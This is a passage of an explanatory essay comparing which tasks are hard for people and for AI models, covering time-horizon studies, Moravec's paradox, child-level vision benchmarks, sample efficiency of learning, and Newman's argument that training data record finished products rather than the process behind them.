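Working time matters much less in a broad sample of office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks from the US government's list of occupational tasks. Workers with relevant experience judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits and estimated how long the task would take a person. A tenfold increase in working time lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. With METR's average slope, the same increase would lower it from 60% to 17%. Working time had no statistically significant effect in roughly half of the job families.

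Some of this difference could come from the methods. The workers estimated the times rather than measuring them, and random estimation errors flatten the curve. The sample also excluded tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that AI would save little time. In addition, a manager may accept a written answer with small mistakes, while a program that fails its test counts as a complete failure. The most likely explanation is still that many office tasks take a long time because there is a lot to write, without each part depending on the one before.

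METR's earlier set of tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with tasks that should take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

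Newsroom America reports that models were weaker at work that called for judgment than at coding. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The length of human training doesn't clearly explain this gap, since researchers take years to develop this kind of judgment and expert programmers also train for years. The more obvious difference is that a machine can check whether a program runs but can't easily check whether a test design is any good, which makes it harder to train models on such work.

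### Questions that people get wrong

Human failure rates offer another way to compare how hard tasks are for people and for AI models. If the same tasks are hard for both, models should fail more often on the tasks that people fail more often.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared people with nine language models, including GPT-5, on tasks designed for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The people and the language models sorted texts into categories, ranked search results and rated how similar pairs of sentences were. The models tended to some extent to score lower on the tasks where people scored lower, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores across 19 combinations of task and language.

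This correlation compares whole tasks, so it doesn't show whether people and models got the same questions wrong within a task. With only 19 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The low human scores don't mainly reflect a lack of skill either. The people were experienced language-technology practitioners, but they scored only 45.8% when naming the emotion in a text. One of the texts was "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", and it isn't clear that any single label is right. El Assadi and colleagues argue that embedding models beat people on such tasks by reproducing the quirks of the labels. When people grouped scientific papers by subject, a task on which they were compared only with embedding models, they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. They scored 49.2, against 84.6 for the best model. More training in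 linguistics would hardly have helped them guess the dataset's arbitrary labels.

The Dutch puzzles have clearer answers. Each gives three clues that point to different meanings of one word. One answer is *advocaat*, which is a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave 200 puzzles to nine native speakers, with three people attempting each one. The two people who attempted all 200 solved 49.5% and 61.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8%, while the best open-weight model in the study (one that anyone can download) solved 39.3%.

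There were 43 puzzles that no human solved. Even if all of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes had been on those puzzles, it would still have solved nearly half of them. The model therefore solved many puzzles that no human did, though they may still have been harder for it than the others.

Memory probably explains part of this. Van Noord and Voors built the puzzles from Dutch Wikipedia, and they also tried an ordinary keyword search on the Wikipedia descriptions of 2,087 possible answers. The search found the right word 69.0% of the time, more often than the best person. They point out that the comparison is unfair to people because the search had a list of candidates to choose from. But the result shows that a puzzle can be hard for people because the right word doesn't come to mind, which is much less of an obstacle for a system that has the source text or has learned from it.

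Models resemble one another more closely than they resemble people. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. That isn't directly comparable with the 0.52 between people and models, because the tasks and methods differ, but systems with similar training data probably share more weaknesses with each other than with people.

A moderate correlation between human and model scores shows that some sources of difficulty are shared, such as vague instructions and obscure references. But it provides very little evidence about training time, because the people in these studies had similar training for every question. The Dutch solvers, for example, were all native speakers, and no puzzle required a course that another didn't. The correlation could have been anywhere from zero to perfect whether training time has a large effect on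 AI difficulty or none.

Testing the effect of training would require tasks that take people about the same time to do but different amounts of time to train for. Preferably, their answers would also be equally easy for a machine to check. Filan's multiplication and differential equation are one such pair. Anthropic's usage data cover both schooling and task length, so they allow a comparison closer to this than any set of puzzles.

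## Skills that people learn quickly and AI systems find hard

Children can count the mugs on a table, follow one line through a tangle of others and walk across a room years before they can divide fractions. Computers played good checkers decades before they could reliably recognize a cat, which suggests that long human training isn't what makes a task hard for AI. The best-known explanation is that evolution provided most of the training for the skills children learn early, and human training time doesn't count it.

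### Moravec's argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who disagrees with him, quotes the main passages in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

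1. Evolution has worked on the sensory and motor parts of the brain for about a billion years.
2. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it.
3. People judge how hard something is by the effort they notice, and they notice little effort when they see or move.
4. Perception and movement are therefore harder than they seem, and abstract thought is easier than it seems.

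Applying this to computers also requires assuming that engineers will struggle with whatever took evolution a long time, which isn't always true. Erdil points out that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. The argument also has some internal tension, because Moravec thought that human reasoning works only with the support of much older sensorimotor knowledge. If machines need that support too, a machine without it should reason badly.

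### Erdil's version

Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as one H100, a chip widely used for AI. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before turning 30, so the brain has used 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations to learn by then. By 2024, leading AI systems had been trained with at least that much computation and on far more data. Since people were still better at many things, he concluded that the brain must have better learning methods for some tasks.

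Evolution would have produced such methods for skills that are both old and very valuable for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it helps an animal little if its companions are bad at it. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is valuable but too recent.

Erdil also argues that this feels backward because people call a skill hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else. Productivity may differ tenfold between mathematicians, but metabolic efficiency never differs that much between people. On his account, evolution has brought nearly everyone close to the same high level at seeing and moving, so these skills look easy.

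Besides abstract research, he expected AI to take over software engineering, novels, music, digital art and parts of management relatively early. He thought dexterity protected jobs more than working in person did, so he considered teachers and pharmacists less protected than plumbers. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies similar ideas to US jobs. It uses differences in human performance as a stand-in for evolution's influence, and also includes the amount of data, tacit knowledge (know-how that people can't fully state) and the efficiency of learning methods. Because the index is built from the theory, it can't confirm it, and researchers have to test the theory against the mistakes AI systems make.

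### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan argues that nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for AI. Researchers instead think of tasks that interest them, such as playing soccer, which is easy for people and hard for AI, or searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for AI. They ignore many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

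Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and AI, or hard for both, could produce the paradox by itself. Suppose that each of the four combinations of easy and hard contained 100 tasks. Difficulty for people and difficulty for AI would then be unrelated across all 400 tasks, but the 200 left after the omission would show a perfect negative correlation.

Some of Narayanan's examples are less relevant to human training time. No course of study teaches people to predict stock prices reliably, so that task has no training time to compare. Tasks that are easy for both people and AI systems are a bigger problem for Moravec's claim. One example is tic-tac-toe, for which a programmer can write a perfect player in an afternoon.

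In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) show how much the choice of tasks can matter. They gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles of five kinds, including mazes, sudoku and making 24 from four numbers. They used people's response times and the length of the models' reasoning as rough measures of difficulty.

- Among puzzles of the same kind, people and models largely agreed about which were harder. The average correlations were between 0.59 and 0.72.
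- Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

The maze results alone suggest that people and AI find the same things hard, but the pooled results from the puzzles suggest the opposite. With only five kinds of puzzle, neither result is strong evidence about tasks in general.

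In ordinary computer work, AI agents tend to do worse on tasks that people rate as harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long workflows that people had rated by expected difficulty. The agents did poorly on 76.3% of the tasks rated hard, 57.4% of those rated medium and 44.4% of those rated easy. Many tasks are therefore hard for both people and AI, as Narayanan says, but the agents also struggled with many easy tasks, often because these required close timing or checking what was on the screen.

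Narayanan is right, then, that nobody has established a general negative relation. It could still be true, more narrowly, that perception and movement are harder for AI than their short training times suggest.

#### Whether reasoning is easy for AI

Moravec admired STRIPS, a planning program of the 1970s that could work out how to stack blocks. Narayanan replies that such programs succeed only in closed domains, where someone can specify all the rules. In open domains such as law or scientific research, reasoning requires common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox also count as hard for AI. He suspects that there may be no separate skill of reasoning for machines to master. He thinks the real limits may be a lack of quick, accurate feedback and of knowledge about the world, both of which limit people too.

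This is a good diagnosis of the old programs, but his broader view that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth no longer holds for mathematics. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. Because a computer can check a proof, this success fits his explanation about feedback better than it fits his conclusion. METR's finding that models were poor at designing useful tests of AI systems also fits his explanation.

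Language models also give some reason to doubt his suggestion that abstract reasoning can't be learned without everything that animal brains learned first. They do need a great deal of background knowledge, which STRIPS lacked, but they got most of it from text, without a body. Reasoning therefore seems to depend less on sensorimotor experience than either Moravec or Narayanan supposed.

#### Whether vision was ever a good example

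People used to cite computer vision as proof of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) greatly improved object recognition. Narayanan notes that researchers had most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, and mainly lacked the hardware. He thinks the paradox now gives people the same false comfort about robots.

Moravec's defenders can answer that vision still came decades after checkers, as his argument predicts. But the argument predicts the order of advances without their dates, which limits its use. Nobody in 2010 could have used it to predict that a breakthrough in vision was two years away.

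Recent progress supports Narayanan's warning. When OSWorld, an earlier set of everyday computer tasks, came out in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best agents exceeded 85% on a revised version by July 2026. The folding robots of 2026 closed a similar gap in a skill that requires both perception and movement.

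### Testing models on what children can do

Ordering abilities by the age at which children acquire them gives a list close to the one Moravec had in mind. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this ordering to test 230 models that accept images, with 1,503 questions about 12 abilities. One of the earliest is object permanence, such as knowing that a ball still exists when a cup covers it. Later ones include working out how the parts of a machine will move. People did well on all the abilities, but the models did worse on the early ones than on the later ones. Larger models also improved less on the early abilities.

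*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 visual questions that depend as little as possible on language. Adults got 94.1% right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. When counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, the adults were always right and Gemini was right 20.5% of the time. On a 20-question version, most models scored below the average three-year-old, and the best model was about 20 points behind six-year-olds.

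Chen and colleagues think that models lose detail because they turn images into something like verbal descriptions. A person can keep their eyes on one line as it crosses others, but a model describes the line as a series of turns and may continue along the wrong one at a crossing. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because three image generators that could answer by drawing on the picture, without needing words, also failed every maze.

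#### Comparisons with schoolchildren

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tests: mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, understanding other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns and mental rotation. In the mental rotation test, the child sees a shape and has to tell a rotated copy from a mirror image.

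Models did well on language and mathematics. Two of the commercial models, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every mathematics question in the analysis right. But every model did only about as well as guessing on mental rotation, and even the best ones had trouble with visual patterns.

Despite these failures, the tests that were harder for children also tended to be harder for models, and this agreement was closer for better models. Moravec's paradox predicts the opposite, though this finding is based on only six tests. Results within the mathematics test seem to fit the paradox better. Children did worst on multiplication and fractions, which take years of school to reach, while the hardest questions for models involved counting objects in a picture.

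The commercial models in this study were not the strongest of 2026, and Tan and colleagues shrank the images and capped answer length. They note that specialized vision networks can solve mental rotation, so the failure isn't a limit of neural networks in general.

#### Counting zeros

Economists who study motivation often pay people to do dull tasks. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of these tasks to 23 models as screenshots, with 20 attempts per model at each task:

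| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding the two numbers in a grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Reading distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of special characters | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits | 27.2% |
| Solving a small sudoku | 25.0% |

None of these tasks requires much more than a primary school education, so differences in human training can't explain a range from 25% to 100%. Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the sudokus.

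Belotti and colleagues argue that the three hardest tasks expose other weaknesses besides poor vision. Sudoku requires reasoning about rows, columns and boxes together, models are known to be bad at keeping count, and they tend to tidy up strings that they should copy exactly. However, the researchers marked an answer wrong if the model needed more than 2,048 tokens or two minutes, so some models may have failed at sudoku because they reached a limit before they finished reasoning. Repeating the tasks as text, with higher limits, would show how much of the difficulty comes from reading the image.

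#### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent test covers much stronger models. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions without tools such as a calculator. The researchers dropped flawed questions and any that fewer than three people solved. They kept 136 questions and added three close variants of each.

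The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Individual people got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, so the best models are no longer worse than people at these tasks overall. But the models are less consistent than their single-attempt scores suggest. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on four attempts at all four variants of a question, the top five averaged 85.8%. The researchers didn't give people this repeated test.

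Across 19 categories of questions, models tended to be more accurate where people were less accurate (rank correlation −0.64). Models almost always solved the logic puzzles, on which people were least accurate. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but were among the models' weakest categories.

This is the clearest support for Moravec in any of these tests, but Narayanan's objection about samples applies to it. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that looked easy for people and that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. This excluded tasks that are easy for both people and models, or hard for both. Human accuracy also varied little, from 76% on mathematical and rule-following questions to 84% on visual ones.

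#### Which failures are visual

Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on this exam, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. A model can check a calculation by writing it out, but if it has misread the picture, further reasoning will often start from the same mistake.

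The failures in these studies divide roughly as follows:

| Failure | Is it visual? |
|---|---|
| Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image | Yes; 31% of wrong answers on the November exam |
| Miscounting objects in an image | Yes, at least mostly; 23% of wrong answers |
| Confusing a rotated shape with its mirror image | Probably |
| Miscounting zeros in a screenshot | Unclear; the model may misread the grid or lose count |
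| Failing a sudoku in a screenshot | Partly; it also takes many steps of reasoning |
| Giving the usual answer to a riddle with altered wording, or accepting a false premise | No; 8% of wrong answers |
| Slipping in a simple text procedure | No; 111 of 132 cases came from the smallest models |

The riddle mistakes come from familiarity rather than perception. A model that has seen a famous riddle many times gives the famous answer and misses the changed detail. People make this kind of mistake too. In the human trials, three of the four people who were asked about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

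### How much experience people and machines need

The best models now make few mistakes on many of these simple tasks, but they needed far more data than a child does to learn them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI systems have made little clear progress in recent years on sample efficiency, which is how much competence a learner gains from a given amount of experience. He argues that they have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data.

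The table combines his estimates for language and driving with figures for other skills. The machine figures for the two games come from DeepMind, which developed the programs that played them. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in 2017 before it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In early 2019, each of the StarCraft programs first imitated recorded human games, then played for the equivalent of up to 200 years. The folding figure is the largest amount of recorded robot work in the *DeMaVLA* study. The human figures for the games are rough guesses that assume an hour per game of Go and 20,000 hours of practice for a StarCraft professional.

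| Skill | Human experience | AI experience | AI experience as a multiple of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 50,000 to over 1 million |
| Driving | 20 hours, after 16 years of everyday life | Tens of thousands of years or more | At least 1,000 to 10,000, counting the 16 years |
| Go | 30,000 games | 4.9 million games | About 160 |
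| StarCraft II | 20,000 hours | Up to 1.75 million hours per program | About 90 |
| Folding a shirt | One demonstration, after a childhood of handling things | 5,000 hours of recorded robot work | 300,000, or less than 1 if childhood counts |

These multiples don't consistently rise or fall with human training time, and they aren't strictly comparable. A language model also learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from its trillions of tokens, which no adult learns from 200 million, and AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person. A multiple also tends to look very large when the human figure is small.

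The larger multiple for folding assumes a one-minute demonstration. A child is awake for 5,000 hours in a little over a year, so a six-year-old has several times as many hours of general experience as the robot had of recorded work. But the child spent few of those hours on laundry, and the robot model had already learned from images and text.

Robots still learn less predictable work much more slowly than people do. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots can't yet do complex, open-ended tasks by themselves, even with millions of hours of recorded demonstrations to learn from.

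#### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has adjustable numbers. Patel doubts that this explains the gap in sample efficiency. He relies on a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for the error *L* that a language model makes when predicting text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

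Here *N* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training data. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited size and data, and the other letters are constants. If developers have divided their computation between size and data in the best way, the size term is *β*/*α* times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + *β*/*α* without increasing the total error, which means that the model could make do with less data by a factor of

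(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

With the published values, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Even an infinitely large model would therefore need thousands of times as much text as a person.

The calculation shows that size alone won't close the gap for models of this kind. A better learning method could still close it, because it would change the constants or the formula itself. Patel similarly concludes that people are on a different curve.

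### Whether evolution counts as human training

One reply to all these comparisons is that people don't start from nothing. If evolution trained the brain for a billion years, a language model's trillions of training tokens might only make up for what people inherit.

Erdil and Patel both answer that the genome is too small to pass on that much learning. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each, which is less than a hundred-thousandth as much. Genes can specify the brain's general layout, its methods of learning and some instincts, but not the strengths of its connections, which people have to learn during their lives.

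This weakens Moravec's claim that the brain has a billion years of experience encoded in it. Evolution passed on something closer to a good design for a learner. The counterpart in AI is the work of the researchers who designed neural networks and training methods, and comparisons of sample efficiency usually leave that work out as well. It seems fairer to leave both out than to count evolution as millions of years of practice.

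But a small genome can still give an animal a large head start on some skills. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from experience. If human babies get comparable help with seeing and grasping, even a few megabytes of well-chosen instructions could save them a lot of practice. The genome's size limits how much information evolution can pass on, but it isn't a measure of how useful that information is. So Moravec could be right about movement even though evolution hasn't stored its experience in the way he described.

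Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pretraining. He says developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading guides for a single skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. This is a strong point about office skills, but it isn't true of every skill, since Sunday's pretrained robot learned a new way to fold a garment from one demonstration.

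Another reply is that the count of 200 million words leaves out what children see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including the senses would raise a child's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He doubts that this extra data explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general. His argument is reasonable for language and reasoning but less convincing for driving or folding, where experience of seeing and handling objects is clearly relevant.

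### What copying changes

Developers can tolerate poor sample efficiency because they can copy a trained system. If 100 million people each practice driving for 20 hours, that totals 2 billion hours. Multiplying sixteen years by Patel's estimated factor of 1,000 to 10,000 gives 140 million to 1.4 billion hours for a single driving system. So if his estimate is about right, a very inefficient machine could still need less practice than all the learners it replaces, provided it drives well enough everywhere they do.

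Patel makes the same argument about office work. Developers can spread the cost of training a model across billions of conversations, so teaching it a skill may be worthwhile even if the training is very inefficient. In this respect, a skill that takes people ten years to learn may be a better target than one that takes ten minutes, because employers save more by not having to train each person.

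Copying helps less when few people need the skill or when the work keeps changing. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly present problems unlike anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than now.

A skill that people learn quickly can also be hard for an AI system if there are no examples to train it on. A stagehand might learn to run one theater's old lighting desk in an afternoon by watching a colleague. If the manual is lost and nobody has recorded the desk in use, a model has almost nothing to learn from.

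## What records of finished work leave out

Law, medicine and mathematics, unlike the old lighting desk, are the subject of an enormous number of publications. But most of these publications record finished work, such as a court opinion or a proof, without the attempts that led to it. They therefore give a model the results of people's long training, but much less information about how people reached those results.

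### Three omissions in one proof

Calculus textbooks prove that the function *x*² is continuous at 2, which roughly means that *x*² stays close to 4 as long as *x* stays close to 2. More exactly, for every positive number *ε*, however small, there has to be a positive number *δ* such that *x*² is within *ε* of 4 whenever *x* is within *δ* of 2. A typical proof goes like this:

> Let *δ* be the smaller of 1 and *ε*/5. If |*x* − 2| < *δ*, then *x* lies between 1 and 3, so |*x* + 2| < 5. Therefore |*x*² − 4| = |*x* − 2| × |*x* + 2| < (*ε*/5) × 5 = *ε*.

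Hardly anyone would think of *ε*/5 first. The author probably split *x*² − 4 into (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2), noticed that *x* + 2 might be large, decided to keep *x* within 1 of 2 so that *x* + 2 would stay below 5, and only then divided *ε* by 5. The printed proof opens with the result and omits this scratch work. Drafts, dead ends, checks and thoughts like these are the production steps of a particular piece of work.

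The proof also omits how its author learned to write it. They had to learn what a function is and practice factoring. They may have handed in bad proofs in which *δ* depended on *x*, until a teacher explained why that isn't allowed.

Finally, the proof relies on tacit knowledge, including know-how that people could state but haven't written down. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that even school algebra depends on such knowledge (*The TEA Set*, 1974). People know without being told that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and that it can stand for a different number in the next problem. Readers of the continuity proof have to know that the writer can choose *δ* but must find one that works whatever *ε* is given.

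It would take different kinds of records to fill these gaps:

| Omission | What could record it |
|---|---|
| Production steps | Saved drafts, or the author thinking aloud; for this proof, half a page of notes |
| Learning path | Textbooks and exercises preserve the order of lessons, but few people keep their mistakes |
| Tacit knowledge | Recordings of people at work, or a very large number of examples |

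### Older complaints about finished work

Scientists complained about these omissions long before language models existed. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist Peter Medawar answered yes. He objected that papers present the results first and discuss them afterward, as if researchers collected facts with an empty mind and a theory then emerged. He didn't mean that the results were false. He said researchers actually start with a guess, which determines what experiments they do and which observations they consider relevant. He wanted papers to open with the discussion, which would show readers the guess that survived, though not necessarily the ones that failed.

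Medawar made an exception for deduction, where he thought discovery and proof could be the same act. He probably conceded too much, because whoever wrote the continuity proof would have found its steps in a different order from the printed one.

Scientists could write down most of what Medawar found missing from papers, but tacit knowledge is harder to record. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) credits the chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have such knowledge. Collins describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat, and he attributes at least some of the delay to know-how that hadn't reached them.

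Collins's earlier study followed the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defense laboratory announced in 1970. The next year, he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. But several people Collins had spoken to had tried to build one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

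One laser design needed specially shaped electrodes. The laboratory that supplied the equations for the shape also gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. Another group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

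Not all the missing information was tacit in the strict sense. Some authors deliberately held details back. Other details, such as a property of one laser's transformer, were missing because nobody had realized they mattered. The builders also didn't fully understand their own devices, and one told Collins he had four conflicting theories of how they worked.

Collins didn't claim that building the laser from publications was impossible, since someone could always reinvent it. The Canadians who built the first one had no working laser to visit. They succeeded by trial and error, despite assurances that the principle couldn't work. Personal contact was therefore a faster way to acquire the skill, but not the only way.

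### Newman's argument about language models

The software engineer Steve Newman raised a similar concern about AI in *Process vs. Product* (2023), an essay on Am I Stronger Yet?, his blog. Language models are trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories and on working code, he wrote, but not on how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots or how the code was debugged. A textbook author, too, may notice halfway through a chapter that it depends on an idea planned for a later one, and go back to change the outline.

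His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The training data consist mostly of finished products.
2. A product doesn't determine the process that made it.
3. Doing complex tasks well requires the process.
4. A model trained on these data will therefore be bad at complex tasks.

The conclusion follows only if the model can't learn the process from another source. Newman recognized this and discussed recording people at work and letting models practice, but he expected both to be expensive and thought developers might have to repeat the effort for every skill.

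#### Whether the data are mostly products

The first premise is largely true of pretraining, but there are many exceptions. The web also contains worked solutions, successive versions of programs, and forum threads where people look for a bug together. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) counts corrected drafts and logged decisions among the material language models work from.

Newman's example of long multiplication is weaker than it looks, because plenty of web pages explain the method. He wrote that language models aren't taught any algorithms, and that GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3,523 by 5,573. People write out every line of a particular calculation less often than they explain the method.

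He also described a coding tool that Google had trained on the edits programmers made, rather than on their finished files. When the researchers gave it a blank file, it first wrote a simple working program and then added features one by one, much as a developer would. But the training data left out whatever programmers did outside the editor, such as running the program or spending five minutes thinking.

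For some skills, the shortage is worse than Newman's premise implies, because there is no finished product to learn from. Skycak argues in *The LLM Training Corpus is a Small Subset of All Knowledge* that people have never publicly written down most of what they know. The share is hard to measure, but the claim is very plausible.

#### Whether a product reveals its process

Newman's second premise is true of a single product. Someone could have arrived at *ε*/5 by working backward, by trying numbers until one worked, or by copying it from a friend. But a model is trained on many similar proofs. With the same method, the divisor is 7 for *x*² at 3 and 21 at 10. The model could learn from such examples that the divisor for *x*² at *a* is 2*a* + 1, even if nobody has written down the rule.

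A model can learn this rule without learning the reasoning behind it. A model that had learned only the rule would fail on *x*³ at 2, where the reasoning gives 19. More varied examples would make the reasoning more useful for prediction, but they wouldn't guarantee that the model learns it.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrated this with hash functions in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing the string is quick, but with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text except by trying possibilities.

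Suppose a web page shows the hash of a random eight-letter password, followed by the password. Its author chose the password, computed the hash once and printed the two in reverse order. A model reading the page sees the hash first, so to predict the password it would have to search 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities.

A model that can't reverse the hash can do no better than give every letter a probability of 1/26. Its prediction error is −log₂(1/26), or 4.7 bits, per letter, which comes to about 38 bits for the whole password. A model that could reverse the hash would have no error. Predicting the password better would therefore require an ability that the page's author didn't need. If the password came before the hash, the model would only have to compute the hash.

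The continuity proof is a mild example of this. The 5 appears in its first line, before the explanation, so a model has to do the scratch work before writing that line or recognize the pattern. Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in a fixed number of internal steps.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who thought that models trained on human text couldn't become smarter than the people who wrote it. The hash example refutes that claim, but it doesn't show that models will learn everything that would improve their predictions. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, replied that a system with limited resources has little reason to use them on strings that take an extreme amount of computation to predict.

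The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared the situation to a game of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but that doesn't make winning a third of the time impressive.

The example partly supports Newman, because omitting steps can make a text much harder to predict. But it also shows that pretraining favors models that can reconstruct the missing steps when this is feasible. Reconstruction is easy for *ε*/5 and infeasible for a good hash. Formal results on learning without intermediate steps help explain some of the cases in between.

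#### Whether a model needs the human process

The third premise is the weakest. A model must acquire a skill somehow, but not necessarily the way people do. Banister rail worked as well as electrodes filed to shape, and a calculator multiplies correctly using a different method from the one children learn.

Newman makes the same point about Go. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and was right 57% of the time. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and beat it.

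*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly warns against confusing what a system is trained to do with how it works inside. We can describe people as predicting what they will see and hear next, but that tells us little about how they solve an equation.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano distinguished a model that predicts the outcome of a news story directly from one that predicts how a person would reason about it. The second may reach the right answer for the same reasons the person would. He thought imitating human reasoning was probably the most useful approach for most economically relevant tasks. If he was right, written reasoning is valuable training data even when a model could solve the task another way.

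A model that looks for its own method also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. A game of Go has a winner, a laser either works or doesn't, and a computer can check a proof. But Newman asked how anyone would judge a million machine-written novels. His premise is more plausible for novels, because learning how good writers revise may be easier than defining what makes a novel good.

A record of how an expert learned is easier to replace than a record of how they produced a piece of work. A model doesn't need the particular bad proofs that a mathematician wrote as a student. It may need to make mistakes and have them corrected, but it can do that in its own practice.

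### How Newman's predictions turned out

Newman made several predictions on the basis of this argument. Some held up much better than others:

| Newman's view in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Getting a model to split up a complex task and handle the pieces won't go very far | Mostly wrong; agents plan, revise and complete software tasks that take people hours |
| Models will need training on how to construct and refine solutions | Right; reinforcement learning became a major part of training |
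| Developers may need to solve the training problem separately for each skill | Partly right; they pay for training in particular skills, but models also transfer what they learn |
| Open-ended work will be hard to evaluate | Largely right; METR still found none of the AI-designed tests useful |

He called language models a side track on the way to human-level general intelligence, but listed three ways he could be wrong. Models might learn from as little data as people do, learn to talk themselves through complex problems, or see so many finished products that they no longer need the process.

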